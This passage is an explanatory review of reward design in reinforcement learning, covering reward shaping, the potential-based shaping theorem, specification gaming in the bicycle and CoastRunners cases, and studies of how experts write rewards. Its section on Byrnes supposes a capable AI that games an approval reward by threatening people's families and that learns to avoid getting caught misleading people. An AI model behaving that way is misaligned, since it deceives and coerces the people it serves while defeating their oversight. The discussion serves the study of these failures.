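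Part of this advantage came from faster reactions and better aim, but the programs still won more often than humans after the researchers reduced the programs' accuracy to a human level. The comparison with hand-tuned rewards doesn't isolate the effect of evolving the rewards, because the full system had other new features, such as a memory that worked on two timescales. The makers of the game had also already decided which events deserved points, so the outer level only had to find how much each was worth.

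### Hunger as a reward

Biologists can't read an animal's reward function, but they can propose one and compare its predictions with behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the fact that an animal has to keep its temperature, blood sugar, water and so on close to certain ideal levels. They define the *drive* as the distance from those levels,

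D(H) = ( Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

where hᵢ is the current level of the i-th quantity, h*ᵢ is its ideal level, and m and n are constants. The reward for eating or drinking something is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D(H before) − D(H after)

Suppose that food is the only need and n is twice m, so that the drive is the square of the deficit. A mouthful that reduces the deficit from 5 to 4 then brings a reward of 9, while one that reduces it from 1 to 0 brings a reward of only 1. Food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, as experiments with rats confirm.

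Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises this reward keeps its body as close as possible to the ideal levels over time, provided it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the total reward for any route is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, however dangerous the route was. For example, an animal with a drive of 2 could go straight to 0, or let the drive rise to 6 and then bring it down to 0. Both routes earn a total of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route still earns 2, but the detour earns −4 + 0.9 × 6 = 1.4.

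Even this reward would come too late if the animal had to digest its food first. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a mouthful will help, and gives the reward at once. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not a key that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Yet when other animals received water by both routes, they stopped pecking after the same total amount, whatever the proportions. The animals learned to peck because of the quick signal from the mouth, but stopped in response to the slower signal from the body.

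Keramati and Gutkin successfully simulated this experiment and several others, but they already knew the results and could choose constants that fit them. Drive reduction also doesn't explain the rats that explored when they were hungry. It may be a good account of hunger and thirst, with curiosity as a separate inner reward.

### When conditions change

Animals will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories, so taste overestimates its food value. Inner rewards like this depend on regularities in the world, such as sweet things usually containing sugar, and mislead when those regularities no longer hold.

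Learned behaviour can often adjust within a lifetime. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received the same cue each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days they learned to counteract the drop. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. After four such sessions, the response had weakened. The animals could relearn because their ideal temperature hadn't changed, so the reward was still a good guide. If the reward itself is out of date, more learning may not help.

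*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) tested this in a simulated world of creatures that eat, breed and die. They live for up to 200 seconds at first and learn continuously. Their reward is a weighted sum that includes food, offspring, pain and coins. The coins are useless, but at first each one adds 0.3 points to the reward, the same as a unit of food. Bailey steadily increased the supply from 10 coins every ten seconds to more than 100. The creatures spent more and more time collecting coins and less time eating and breeding.

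With fixed rewards, the population died out in all 80 runs, whether or not the creatures could learn or their genes could evolve. Learning only postponed the collapse. When the supply rose at the faster of two rates, populations lasted about 5,000 seconds on average without learning and about 7,900 with it.

In other runs, the rewards could change from one generation to the next. Each creature inherited its mother's reward weights, along with an expectation of how much of each reward it should have collected by a given age. If a mother had collected more reward from coins than expected, she passed on a slightly higher weight for coins, and if she had collected less, a slightly lower one. Keen coin collectors had fewer offspring, so the lower weights spread. The coin weight fell from 0.3 to about 0.04, and 18 of 22 populations survived.

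However, Bailey notes that the creatures would have earned more reward by collecting fewer coins even under the original fixed weights, which included 1 point for each offspring and −1 for an early death. The creatures died out before they discovered this. Changing the weights helped limited learners that had only one chance, much as the better rewards had helped in the boxes experiment.

An outer signal can correct an inner one only if the population survives long enough. When picking up a coin gave the creatures energy and helped them to breed, its reward weight rose to the maximum of 1. When coins were mildly poisonous and the supply rose slowly, 9 of 12 populations learned to avoid them in time. With a stronger poison and a faster rise, all 12 died out. When genes evolved as well as rewards, the population died out in all 12 runs at the faster rate of increase for ordinary coins, perhaps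 because harmful mutations reduced the population before the rewards had changed enough.

Bailey's creatures also have an advantage over animals, since they pass on changes that result from their own experience. A mother's genes don't change according to what she has collected, so the process is closer to parents teaching their children what to value, and presumably much faster than natural selection. But it can only adjust rewards for things already in the reward function, so a creature with no term for coins couldn't have learned to value them when they became useful.

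### Too little correction and too much

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, argues that using the outer signal to correct the inner one as often as possible can be as dangerous as correcting it too little. He considers a future AI that learns roughly as he thinks the brain does. One part learns how the world works. Another learns what to want by adjusting its desires, which are roughly a value function, until they predict the reward accurately.

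If the adjustment goes on indefinitely, the desires match the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. If the reward depends on people's approval, for example, a capable enough system could find that threatening their families is an effective way to get that approval. Researchers call this specification gaming.

One remedy is to stop adjusting the desires once they look right, but the system then keeps whatever it wanted at that moment, which may depend on the order of its experiences or on chance. It also has to apply old ideas to new situations without a reward to correct it. An AI that wants "human flourishing" might have to judge a technology that has some features of flourishing and lacks others, and Byrnes expects it to make mistakes that people would find surprisingly blatant.

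People's desires can also go uncorrected, sometimes by choice. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to find out that he likes it. A fear of spiders can persist through thousands of encounters with harmless ones, because the fear itself sets off the bodily alarm that the brain treats as confirmation.

In Jaderberg and colleagues' system, the outer signal was winning, which was also the true objective, so more correction could hardly do harm unless the game had a bug. Byrnes's outer signal is a reward function that people write, and it is only a stand-in for what they want. Evolution's rewards are likewise only a stand-in for fitness, so an animal that learned to maximise pleasure perfectly might live on saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

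Byrnes doubts that stopping early would leave the system with the desire people intend, because it may not learn that desire first. "Don't mislead people" is no simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", and the second is more directly tied to the reward, since people get annoyed only when they notice.

Byrnes thinks the human brain may avoid part of the problem by correcting some desires only in certain situations. On his account, people learn compassion from others who are physically present, and the brain stops adjusting it when nobody is there. So a person who gets away with harming an absent friend doesn't gradually learn to stop caring. This hypothesis isn't based on an experiment. One reader replied that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning, and that people have often shown no compassion for suffering directly in front of them, as with slavery. Byrnes says he has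 no solution to offer.

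## How added rewards change what is optimised

Engineers who write rewards by hand can't test them on millions of lives, and two of their mistakes became famous. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting rewards as it approached the goal and losing none as it rode away.

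OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar case in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Their program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

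Both learning algorithms worked correctly, and each found a loop with a higher return than the intended behaviour. The game's makers had chosen the boat's points, while Randløv and Alstrøm added their reward to speed up learning, a practice called *reward shaping*.

### A bonus that reverses the best policy

Suppose three places, A, B and G, lie in a row. A learner starts at A and can step to B, and from B it can step to G or back to A. Reaching G earns 3 points and ends the episode, and no other step earns points. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to G has a return of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while walking back and forth between A and B has a return of zero.

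The designer now adds 1 point for every step towards G. The returns become

straight to G: 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 3) = 4.6

back and forth for ever: 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26

The best policy is now to stay away from the goal, because at B the last step is worth 4 points and turning back is worth 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74.

Whether such a bonus does harm depends on its size and the size of the prize. The best policy would have stayed the same with a bonus below about 0.8 points or a prize above about 3.74. The same bonus can therefore be safe in one task and harmful in another. Without discounting, no prize is large enough to prevent this harm. In Klassen's version of the bicycle problem, the agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 3 extra for a step in the right direction, so each trip forward and back gains it a point. After enough trips, its total exceeds the prize of 100 for reaching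 the goal.

The obvious fix is to subtract a point for each step back. In the example, this reduces the value of the loop to 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − … = 0.53, and going to G is best again. But the loop's value is still positive, because the learner gets each bonus one step before the penalty, and discounting reduces the penalty's weight.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that removes this profit exactly. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be higher for states that seem closer to the goal. Moving from s to s′ then earns the added reward

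F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. This is *potential-based shaping*. The theorem states that a policy is optimal with the added rewards if and only if it is optimal without them, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

To prove it, let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. This equals the immediate reward R plus the discounted value of the best next action:

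Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

Writing Q′(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) turns this into

Q′(s, a) = E[ R + F(s, s′) + γ max Q′(s′, a′) ]

This is the equation for optimal values in the task with the added rewards. If γ is below 1, it has only one solution, so Q′ must be that solution. The new values differ from the old ones by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in state s, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

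The same subtraction works for the values of any fixed policy. Klassen points out that a policy that is nearly optimal with the added rewards is therefore nearly optimal without them.

In the example, let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(G) = 0. The added rewards are

| Step | Added reward |
|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| B to A | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| B to G | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

One round trip from A has a return of 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0, so repeating the loop still gives a return of 0. Going to G has a return of 0.9 + 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 2.7. Both returns are the same as without shaping.

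It may look odd that the step into the goal now costs a point, but the learner received that point in advance. The advance is what helps, because it makes B look better than A before the learner has ever reached G. (Keramati and Gutkin's reward for reducing hunger is also a difference between two states, but without the discount factor.)

### Why other bonuses can still be harmless

Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary if the bonus must be safe in every environment. A bonus of 0.5 points for each step towards G isn't potential-based, because a round trip earns a net bonus, but it does no harm when the prize is 3. If the prize were 1, the loop would be worth 2.63 and going to G only 1.85.

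Ng and colleagues showed that every added reward of another form can change the best policy in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. The course notes *Inverse RL* make explicit the assumption that the transitions between states can be anything. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by working out all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

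A designer who knows how a task works may therefore have more freedom in adding rewards than the theorem suggests. But she must first check that no loop or detour earns more reward than the intended route, which is easy when the task has only three places but hard when it is riding a bicycle.

### The ideal potential

Some potentials help much more than others. According to Klassen's slides, learning becomes easy if Φ(s) is the optimal value function, the return from s under the best policy. In the example, Φ(A) is then 2.7, Φ(B) is 3 and Φ(G) is 0. The learner's total reward, including the original reward, is 0 for stepping from A to B, 0 for stepping from B to G, and 0.9 × 2.7 − 3 = −0.57 for stepping back from B to A.

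In general, the best action in every state has an expected reward of zero, and every worse action has a negative expected reward. So the learner can ignore the future and choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward.

A perfect measure of progress like this one amounts to the solution, but a rough estimate may still be useful. Ng and colleagues tested one in a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. This required knowing where the goal was and roughly how often moves went as intended, but not the best action in each square.

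*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Westenbroek and colleagues that falls between these cases. They computed a value function in simulation for a cart that balances a pole, and used it to shape the rewards of a learner that looked only one step ahead. When the value function was too inaccurate, they had to raise the discount factor so that the learner looked further ahead. A poor potential therefore leaves more of the credit assignment to the learner.

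### Where an episode stops

The guarantee can fail when an episode ends. In an episode that starts in state s₀ and stops after N steps in state s_N, the potentials of all the states in between cancel, and the discounted sum of the added rewards is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The learner can't influence the potential of its starting state, but it can influence where the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With a starting potential of zero, the learner gets 1,000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

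Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the added reward on the last step, but the same mismatch can then arise one step before. The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including states where the learner runs out of time. Such a state can keep its usual potential when the learner passes through it in another episode.

It is easy to overlook the rule that the potential must be set to zero when time runs out. Suppose that B has a potential of 10 instead of 1, that every episode stops after three steps, and that the designer forgets to set B's potential to zero at the time limit. A learner that goes from A to B, back to A and to B again never earns the prize, but its added rewards come to 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Going to G is still worth 2.7, so the best policy is to stay near the goal without reaching it.

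This also explains why a constant reward can be harmless in one task and harmful in another. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding c to every reward is the same as giving every state a potential of c/(γ − 1). This doesn't change which behaviour is best in a task that never ends. In a task that does end, the final state would also have this potential, but its potential should be zero. A penalty per step therefore encourages wrong turns in the corridor if a wrong turn ends the attempt.

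### Shaping as a head start

For a learner that keeps a table of Q-values, adding Φ(s) to the table's starting values has exactly the same effect as potential-based shaping, and the designer can leave the rewards alone. Wiewiora (2003) proved this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*.

Suppose the table starts at zero and the learner steps from A to B. With shaping, it receives 0.9 points and raises its estimate for that step towards 0.9. Without shaping, but with the values at B starting at 1 instead, it receives nothing but reaches a state with an estimated value of 1, so it raises its estimate for the step towards 0.9 × 1, the same amount. Wiewiora showed by induction that the changes remain equal for any sequence of experiences. The two learners also choose actions in the same way if their choices depend only on differences between action values, as they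 do in nearly all common methods.

Potential-based shaping gives the learner initial estimates of how good each state is, and experience gradually corrects them. Until they are corrected, bad estimates can seriously hinder learning. Wiewiora warns that starting values that are too low can lead to the exponentially long searches that Koenig and Simmons described.

Even the ideal potential can fail in practice. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value function as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. When the value table started at zero, the learner soon found good routes, though its performance took longer to settle. When the table started at 1 or −1, the learner failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps.

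With starting values of 1, every action does worse than the learner's estimate, so the learner has to try them all, perhaps several times, to find the best. With starting values of −1, almost any action it tries first does better than estimated, so it tends to repeat that action. The optimal policy was the same in every run, and the rewards directly indicated it.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. This changes the reward for each ordinary step by a fixed amount, which the designer can choose to suit the starting values. The drawback is that it changes the reward for ending the episode by much more. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 0.01 points to every ordinary step adds a full point to any step that ends the episode, whether or not it reaches the goal. The learner may then hurry towards any ending it has found. A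 constant with the opposite sign may make it avoid all endings, including the goal.

They also show that a smoothly varying potential sometimes gives the added reward the wrong sign. If a learner moves from a potential of 50 to one of 50.4, with γ at 0.99, its added reward is 0.99 × 50.4 − 50 = −0.104, so it loses points for making progress. The theorem still holds because the added rewards sum to the right total over the whole episode, but the immediate feedback for this step is misleading.

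The theorem therefore guarantees only which policy is best, not which one a learner will have found when training stops. This limit matters more for learners that use neural networks than for those that use tables. Knox remarks in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions, including that the learner uses a table.

### A running robot

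Most early tests of potential-based shaping used small grids or simple machines. Jeon and colleagues tried it on a simulation of the MIT Humanoid robot, in which the learner controlled ten leg joints. The basic reward function rewarded running and turning at the commanded speeds and penalised jerky movements, high torques and falls. The researchers then added three rewards that are common in such work: one for an upright torso, one for keeping the body at a height of 0.60 metres, and one for legs that move symmetrically and don't twist.

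One study compared two ways of adding posture rewards to a robot's basic rewards. In the direct version, the robot gets points at every step for how good its posture is. In the potential-based version, it gets points only for how much its posture has improved since the previous step. The study trained ten policies with each version and ten with the basic rewards alone.

Earlier studies found that potential-based shaping made learning much faster. Here it sped learning up only slightly, and all three groups of runs reached similar scores on the basic rewards. The variance between runs was 0.946 with potential-based rewards, 1.905 with direct rewards and 2.025 with neither. With only ten runs of each kind, a twofold difference in variance could be due to chance.

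Direct and potential-based rewards differed more in how much their weights mattered. The researchers multiplied the weight of one added reward at a time by factors from 0.1 to 10. With heavier direct rewards, the robot kept the prescribed posture but ran worse. The reward for an upright torso did the most harm, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Potential-based rewards worked about equally well over most of the range, so they would take much less time to tune.

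The same pattern appears in the robots' height. With the direct reward, they ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the 0.60 metres the researchers picked by hand. With the potential-based reward, they ran at 0.639 metres and scored slightly better on the basic rewards. Both added rewards stopped the robots from running with their legs turned inwards, which those trained on the basic rewards alone tended to do.

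Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover this experiment. Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable with the discount factor in the added reward, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead. This can be rewritten as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot received a proper potential-based reward plus one hundredth of a direct one. That direct portion is small enough to explain why the weights mattered so little, even at ten times their usual size.

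### What has followed

The review *Learning-based legged locomotion* (2024) mentions Jeon and colleagues' method as a way to make tuning easier, but describes setting reward terms and weights by hand as a standard approach. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) still used this approach, training controllers for a large collection of robot bodies on a long list of weighted rewards and penalties. The penalties started at zero and grew during training, which made the exact weights less important. Even so, the researchers changed four weights for humanoids to improve their gait style.

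*Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) rewards a robot at every step for matching a recorded movement, with separate weights for height, position, rotation and speed. *FORGE* (2026) rewards the timing of a robot's steps and its foot placement.

These researchers may have good reasons to use direct rewards. By the theorem, a potential-based reward can't make a robot prefer a posture that the other rewards don't already favour. Jeon and colleagues' robots ran at a height of 0.639 metres rather than 0.60 because the task didn't require 0.60. If people want a robot to copy a recorded movement, matching the recording is the task itself, so a direct reward is the right way to specify it.

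Evidence about the method's benefits is mixed. *MAPL* (2026) describes a system that learns a reward function from preferences about how a robot should move, then rewards changes in that function's value. In four locomotion tasks, robots learned faster and ended up performing better with this method than when the researchers rewarded the value itself. This is a much larger benefit than Jeon and colleagues found.

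But when the same researchers applied the technique to two other kinds of learned reward, training often became unstable or stopped improving early. They blame the quality of those rewards. A plausible reason is that taking differences amplifies noise. If a learned reward varies erratically from one state to the next, the differences mostly reflect that noise.

### Rewarding the result

The bicycle example supports Sutton and Barto's rule that designers should reward the result and not the method. Rewarding the method can reinforce motion without progress, or discourage a better method that nobody had thought of. According to Knox, their textbook recommends putting knowledge about good behaviour into the initial policy or the initial values instead. Wiewiora's result means that potential-based shaping has the same effect as setting the initial values, at least for a tabular learner.

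The rule is hard to follow when the result is rare. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) points out that Sutton and Barto themselves break it in one of their examples by adding a bonus to encourage exploration.

Researchers often add shaping rewards that may change the best policy, without saying so. Knox reports on a review of 19 papers about self-driving cars, 13 of which used shaping, for example to keep the car near the middle of its lane. He and his colleagues examined eight of these 13 in detail and found that none separated the shaping from the true reward or used a recognised method to keep the best policy the same.

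The review also tested nine reward functions by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher return. Knox illustrates how this can happen with a car that earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and then loses 1 point for crashing. It finishes with 3 points, while the parked car has none.

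Designers might catch such mistakes when they test their rewards. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, which meant training a learner, looking at what it did, adjusting the reward and trying again. Booth and colleagues also studied how well this method works.

The experiment uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The learner can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this task assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The reward function that matches the true score gives 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

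Booth and colleagues first tested 5,196 reward functions on a simple learner with different settings, and ranked them by the true score the learner reached during training. The rankings from different settings were almost unrelated. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates.

One reward function gave 0.1 at each step when the learner was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 at every other step. The learner spent between 87,000 and 102,000 of its 400,000 training steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but only between 5,000 and 20,000 when it was 0.99.

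Many of the 5,196 functions were probably poor, so how they rank against each other matters little. But the researchers also tested 107 expert-written reward functions that specified the task correctly, at least when the food and water were close together. They trained four algorithms with each function, and the correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For two of the algorithms, PPO and A2C, the best reward function was the true score.

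This is relevant to Singh and colleagues' search for the best inner reward, which used a very similar world. Such a search finds a reward that suits one learner but may be a poor choice for another.

The 30 experts, mostly doctoral students, wrote their reward functions in one-hour sessions. Each also chose an algorithm and its settings, and there was a $10 bonus for the ten best results. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, but 97% of the experts added something to it.

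In this tiny task, 83% of the experts' final reward functions made the right behaviour optimal when the food and water were in adjacent corners. Only 47% did when the food and water were in opposite corners.

The experts' most common mistake was to grade each situation by how good it seemed, forgetting that the learner would add up the grades. Only 30% of them ever mentioned that rewards accumulate. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. With these rewards, the best policy is to drink for ever and never eat. A learner that stays beside the water and keeps drinking gets 0.3 points on about nine steps out of ten and loses a point on the tenth, which adds up to roughly 34 points in an episode. If it sets off for food nine steps away, it has a 61% chance of getting thirsty before it arrives.

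Trial and error also led experts to discard good reward functions. Twenty-two experts tried several and submitted one that was correct in the easier layout. Of these, 15 (68%) had earlier tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, a standard algorithm scored about 138,000 with the reward function the expert abandoned and about 1,000 with the one that replaced it. The comparison is a little unfair, because Booth and colleagues used standard algorithms and settings instead of the experts' own, with which the rejected reward function may have done badly. They also studied only one task, and an engineer with months to work on it would probably find more of her mistakes.

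Knox advises designers to write a reward function for the result first and to add any shaping as a separate function. They can then plot the return with and without shaping during training. If the return with shaping keeps rising while the return without it stays flat or falls, the learner is collecting the added rewards at the expense of the task. Designers who combine the two into one number, as in most of the driving papers, can't make this comparison.

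## When dense rewards penalise unfamiliar but effective behaviour

Knox's comparison of returns with and without shaping can't show that the learner left a better method untried. Both returns may rise together and level off while the learner perfects the method its designer had in mind.

Dense rewards can penalise unfamiliar but effective behaviour because designers usually base them on the way they already know of doing a task. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the tube, so the way out is to push them together first. A reward for every millimetre the fingers move apart would penalise pushing them together.

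### A good method with a poor step score

Suppose a learner can do a task in two ways. The familiar method succeeds 60% of the time, and the designer gives its steps an average score of 0.9 out of 1 because they look the way she expects. An unfamiliar method succeeds 80% of the time, but its steps score only 0.5. If the learner gets 1 point for success plus w times the step score, the expected rewards are

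familiar method: 0.6 + 0.9w

unfamiliar method: 0.8 + 0.5w

The two methods earn the same reward when the weight w is 0.5. When w is larger, the familiar method earns more, so even a perfect learner would choose it and fail twice as often as necessary.

With a smaller weight, the unfamiliar method is still the best policy, but the learner may not find it, because people and programs tend to do new things badly at first. Suppose w is 0.25 and the learner's first attempts at the unfamiliar method succeed 20% of the time. Those attempts earn 0.325 on average, compared with 0.825 for the familiar method. The learner would have to succeed 70% of the time with the unfamiliar method to earn as much. Most algorithms make an action less likely after a below-average result, so this learner will probably stop trying the unfamiliar method long before it reaches that rate.

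Removing the step score lowers the threshold only from 70% to 60%. A sparse reward guarantees that the better method is optimal, but the learner still has to practise it long enough to reach that threshold.

These two failures need different remedies. If the reward ranks the wrong method first, the designer has to change the reward, because further training only makes the learner better at the wrong method. If the ranking is right but the learner is stuck, more varied attempts may be enough. By the shaping theorem, potential-based shaping prevents a wrong ranking, but it doesn't prevent a learner from getting stuck.

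### A reaching arm

Vasan and colleagues compared three rewards for a simulated two-joint arm whose fingertip has to reach a target quickly and stay there. The guiding reward subtracts the fingertip's distance from the target at every step and gives 1 point for each step inside the target. The contact reward gives only that 1 point. The minimum-time reward subtracts 1 point per step until the fingertip reaches the target and has almost stopped moving. The researchers trained 30 policies with each reward, using the same algorithm and settings, on an easy version of the task and a hard version with a smaller target.

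The arm learned fast with the guiding reward and almost as fast with the contact reward. It learned more slowly with the minimum-time reward, and its progress varied more from run to run. But the final minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast as the others on the easy version and about twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed on the target longer.

Vasan and colleagues then scored all the policies by the guiding reward. The minimum-time policies did about as well as the guided ones on the easy version and better on the hard one. So on the hard version, the guided learners had failed to find the behaviour that their own reward ranked highest. The guiding reward may not have changed the best policy much, but training with it produced a worse one.

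The contact reward is sparse too, and its policies were also slow, so sparsity can't be the whole explanation. Another likely cause is how much each reward penalises delay. Episodes with the guiding and contact rewards always lasted 1,000 steps. Ignoring discounting, an arm that arrives after 100 steps instead of 50 loses about 5% of its contact reward, while its penalty under the minimum-time reward doubles. The minimum-time task was also the only one that required the arm to stop at the target, which probably helped it stay there.

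The advantage was much smaller on two real robot arms, where the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster. The guiding reward there depended on how much of the camera image the target filled and how close the target was to the centre.

### Mazes with tempting dead ends

In the arm experiment, the guiding reward pointed roughly the right way. Lehman and Stanley tested what happens when a measure of progress is misleading. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze in a fixed time, and selected the networks by how close the robot was to the goal at the end. This score arrives only once per trial but, unlike a pass/fail score, it grades every failure.

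Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal. In the medium maze, the robot could escape them by learning to weave through a harder passage. In the hard maze, it had to pass through areas much further from the goal before reaching it, so the early stages of the right route scored worse than staying in a dead end.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same evolutionary algorithm with a score that ignored the goal. This method, *novelty search*, rewards a robot for ending up somewhere new. If x is the robot's final position and μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest final positions of other robots, in the current population or in an archive of earlier novel ones, its score is

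ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

They also tried giving every robot a random score. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots, and the table gives the number of runs that solved the maze.

| Maze | Closeness to goal | Novelty | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

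In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, while search guided by the closeness score needed 56,334. Novelty search also found simpler networks, with about 25 connections instead of 67.

The random-selection scores show roughly what a pass/fail reward would have achieved, because every robot has the same pass/fail score until one reaches the goal, which makes selection random. The closeness score did far better than random selection in the medium maze but no better in the hard maze, even though it gave almost every failure there a different number.

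But these results don't favour sparse rewards, since novelty search also gives almost every trial an informative score. It succeeded because its score didn't depend on any assumption about the direction of the goal. The method still relies on a robot's final position being what matters about its behaviour, and on there being a limited number of positions to try. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, a robot could keep finding new places by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search rarely solved the maze.

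Researchers designed these mazes to make a closeness score misleading, so the results don't show how often such scores mislead in real problems. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) used a series of increasingly deceptive mazes, and selection for closeness found no solution to the worst of them in 100 runs.

The designer can still measure progress. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) tackled the same kind of maze with a reward for moving towards the goal and no reward for novelty. It split the progress reward into several partial objectives instead of adding them into one total, much as GEPA keeps a separate score for each example. Paolo (2022), in *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms*, describes a method that searches for novelty until it finds a reward, then starts a local search to increase that reward. In his experiments, this found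 high rewards quickly without making exploration less thorough.

### Winning at Go by half a point

In the board game Go, players take turns to place stones, and whoever has more points at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the training of AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board. AlphaGo's reward was zero until the end of the game, then 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A typical game has about 150 moves, with about 250 possibilities for each.

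AlphaGo's network could learn from this reward because it played against earlier versions of itself, so it both won and lost fairly often. A beginner that played only champions would learn nothing from the same reward. The network was first trained to imitate human experts, and after training on wins and losses it beat the imitation-only version in more than 80% of games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues dropped the imitation and trained AlphaGo Zero from scratch, counting the points at the end of each game only to determine the winner. AlphaZero later used the same approach for chess and the Japanese game shogi.

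A conventional Go teacher would have marked down some of AlphaGo's good moves. Go players say that stones on the second line from the edge bring only defeat. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, describe a game in which the program placed six stones there. It gained about four points of territory but gave its opponent a strong position facing the rest of the board, then slowly wore that position down and gained a winning advantage. AlphaGo also invaded corners early in a way that players had long considered unsuitable, and professionals soon tried it too. Baker and Fan chose these examples because they worked, so they don't show how often unconventional moves are good.

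A designer who wanted more information from each game could reward the margin of victory. The margin is also known only at the end, but it distinguishes a narrow loss from a crushing one. However, according to *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), a small chance of a huge win can then outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point.

Suppose that a safe move wins by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, while a gamble wins by 40.5 points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by 10.5. The average margins are

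safe move: 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4

gamble: 0.3 × 40.5 − 0.7 × 10.5 = 4.8

A program rewarded for its margin should gamble, and it will lose most of these games.

In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained a program on the margin of victory, using a 9 by 9 Go board and an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero's method. After 1.4 million games against itself, the program had stopped improving at about 1,500 Elo rating points below a similar program trained on wins and losses. A gap of that size means it would win less than once in 5,000 games against the other program. It also lost 14 of 15 games to one of the researchers, a strong amateur.

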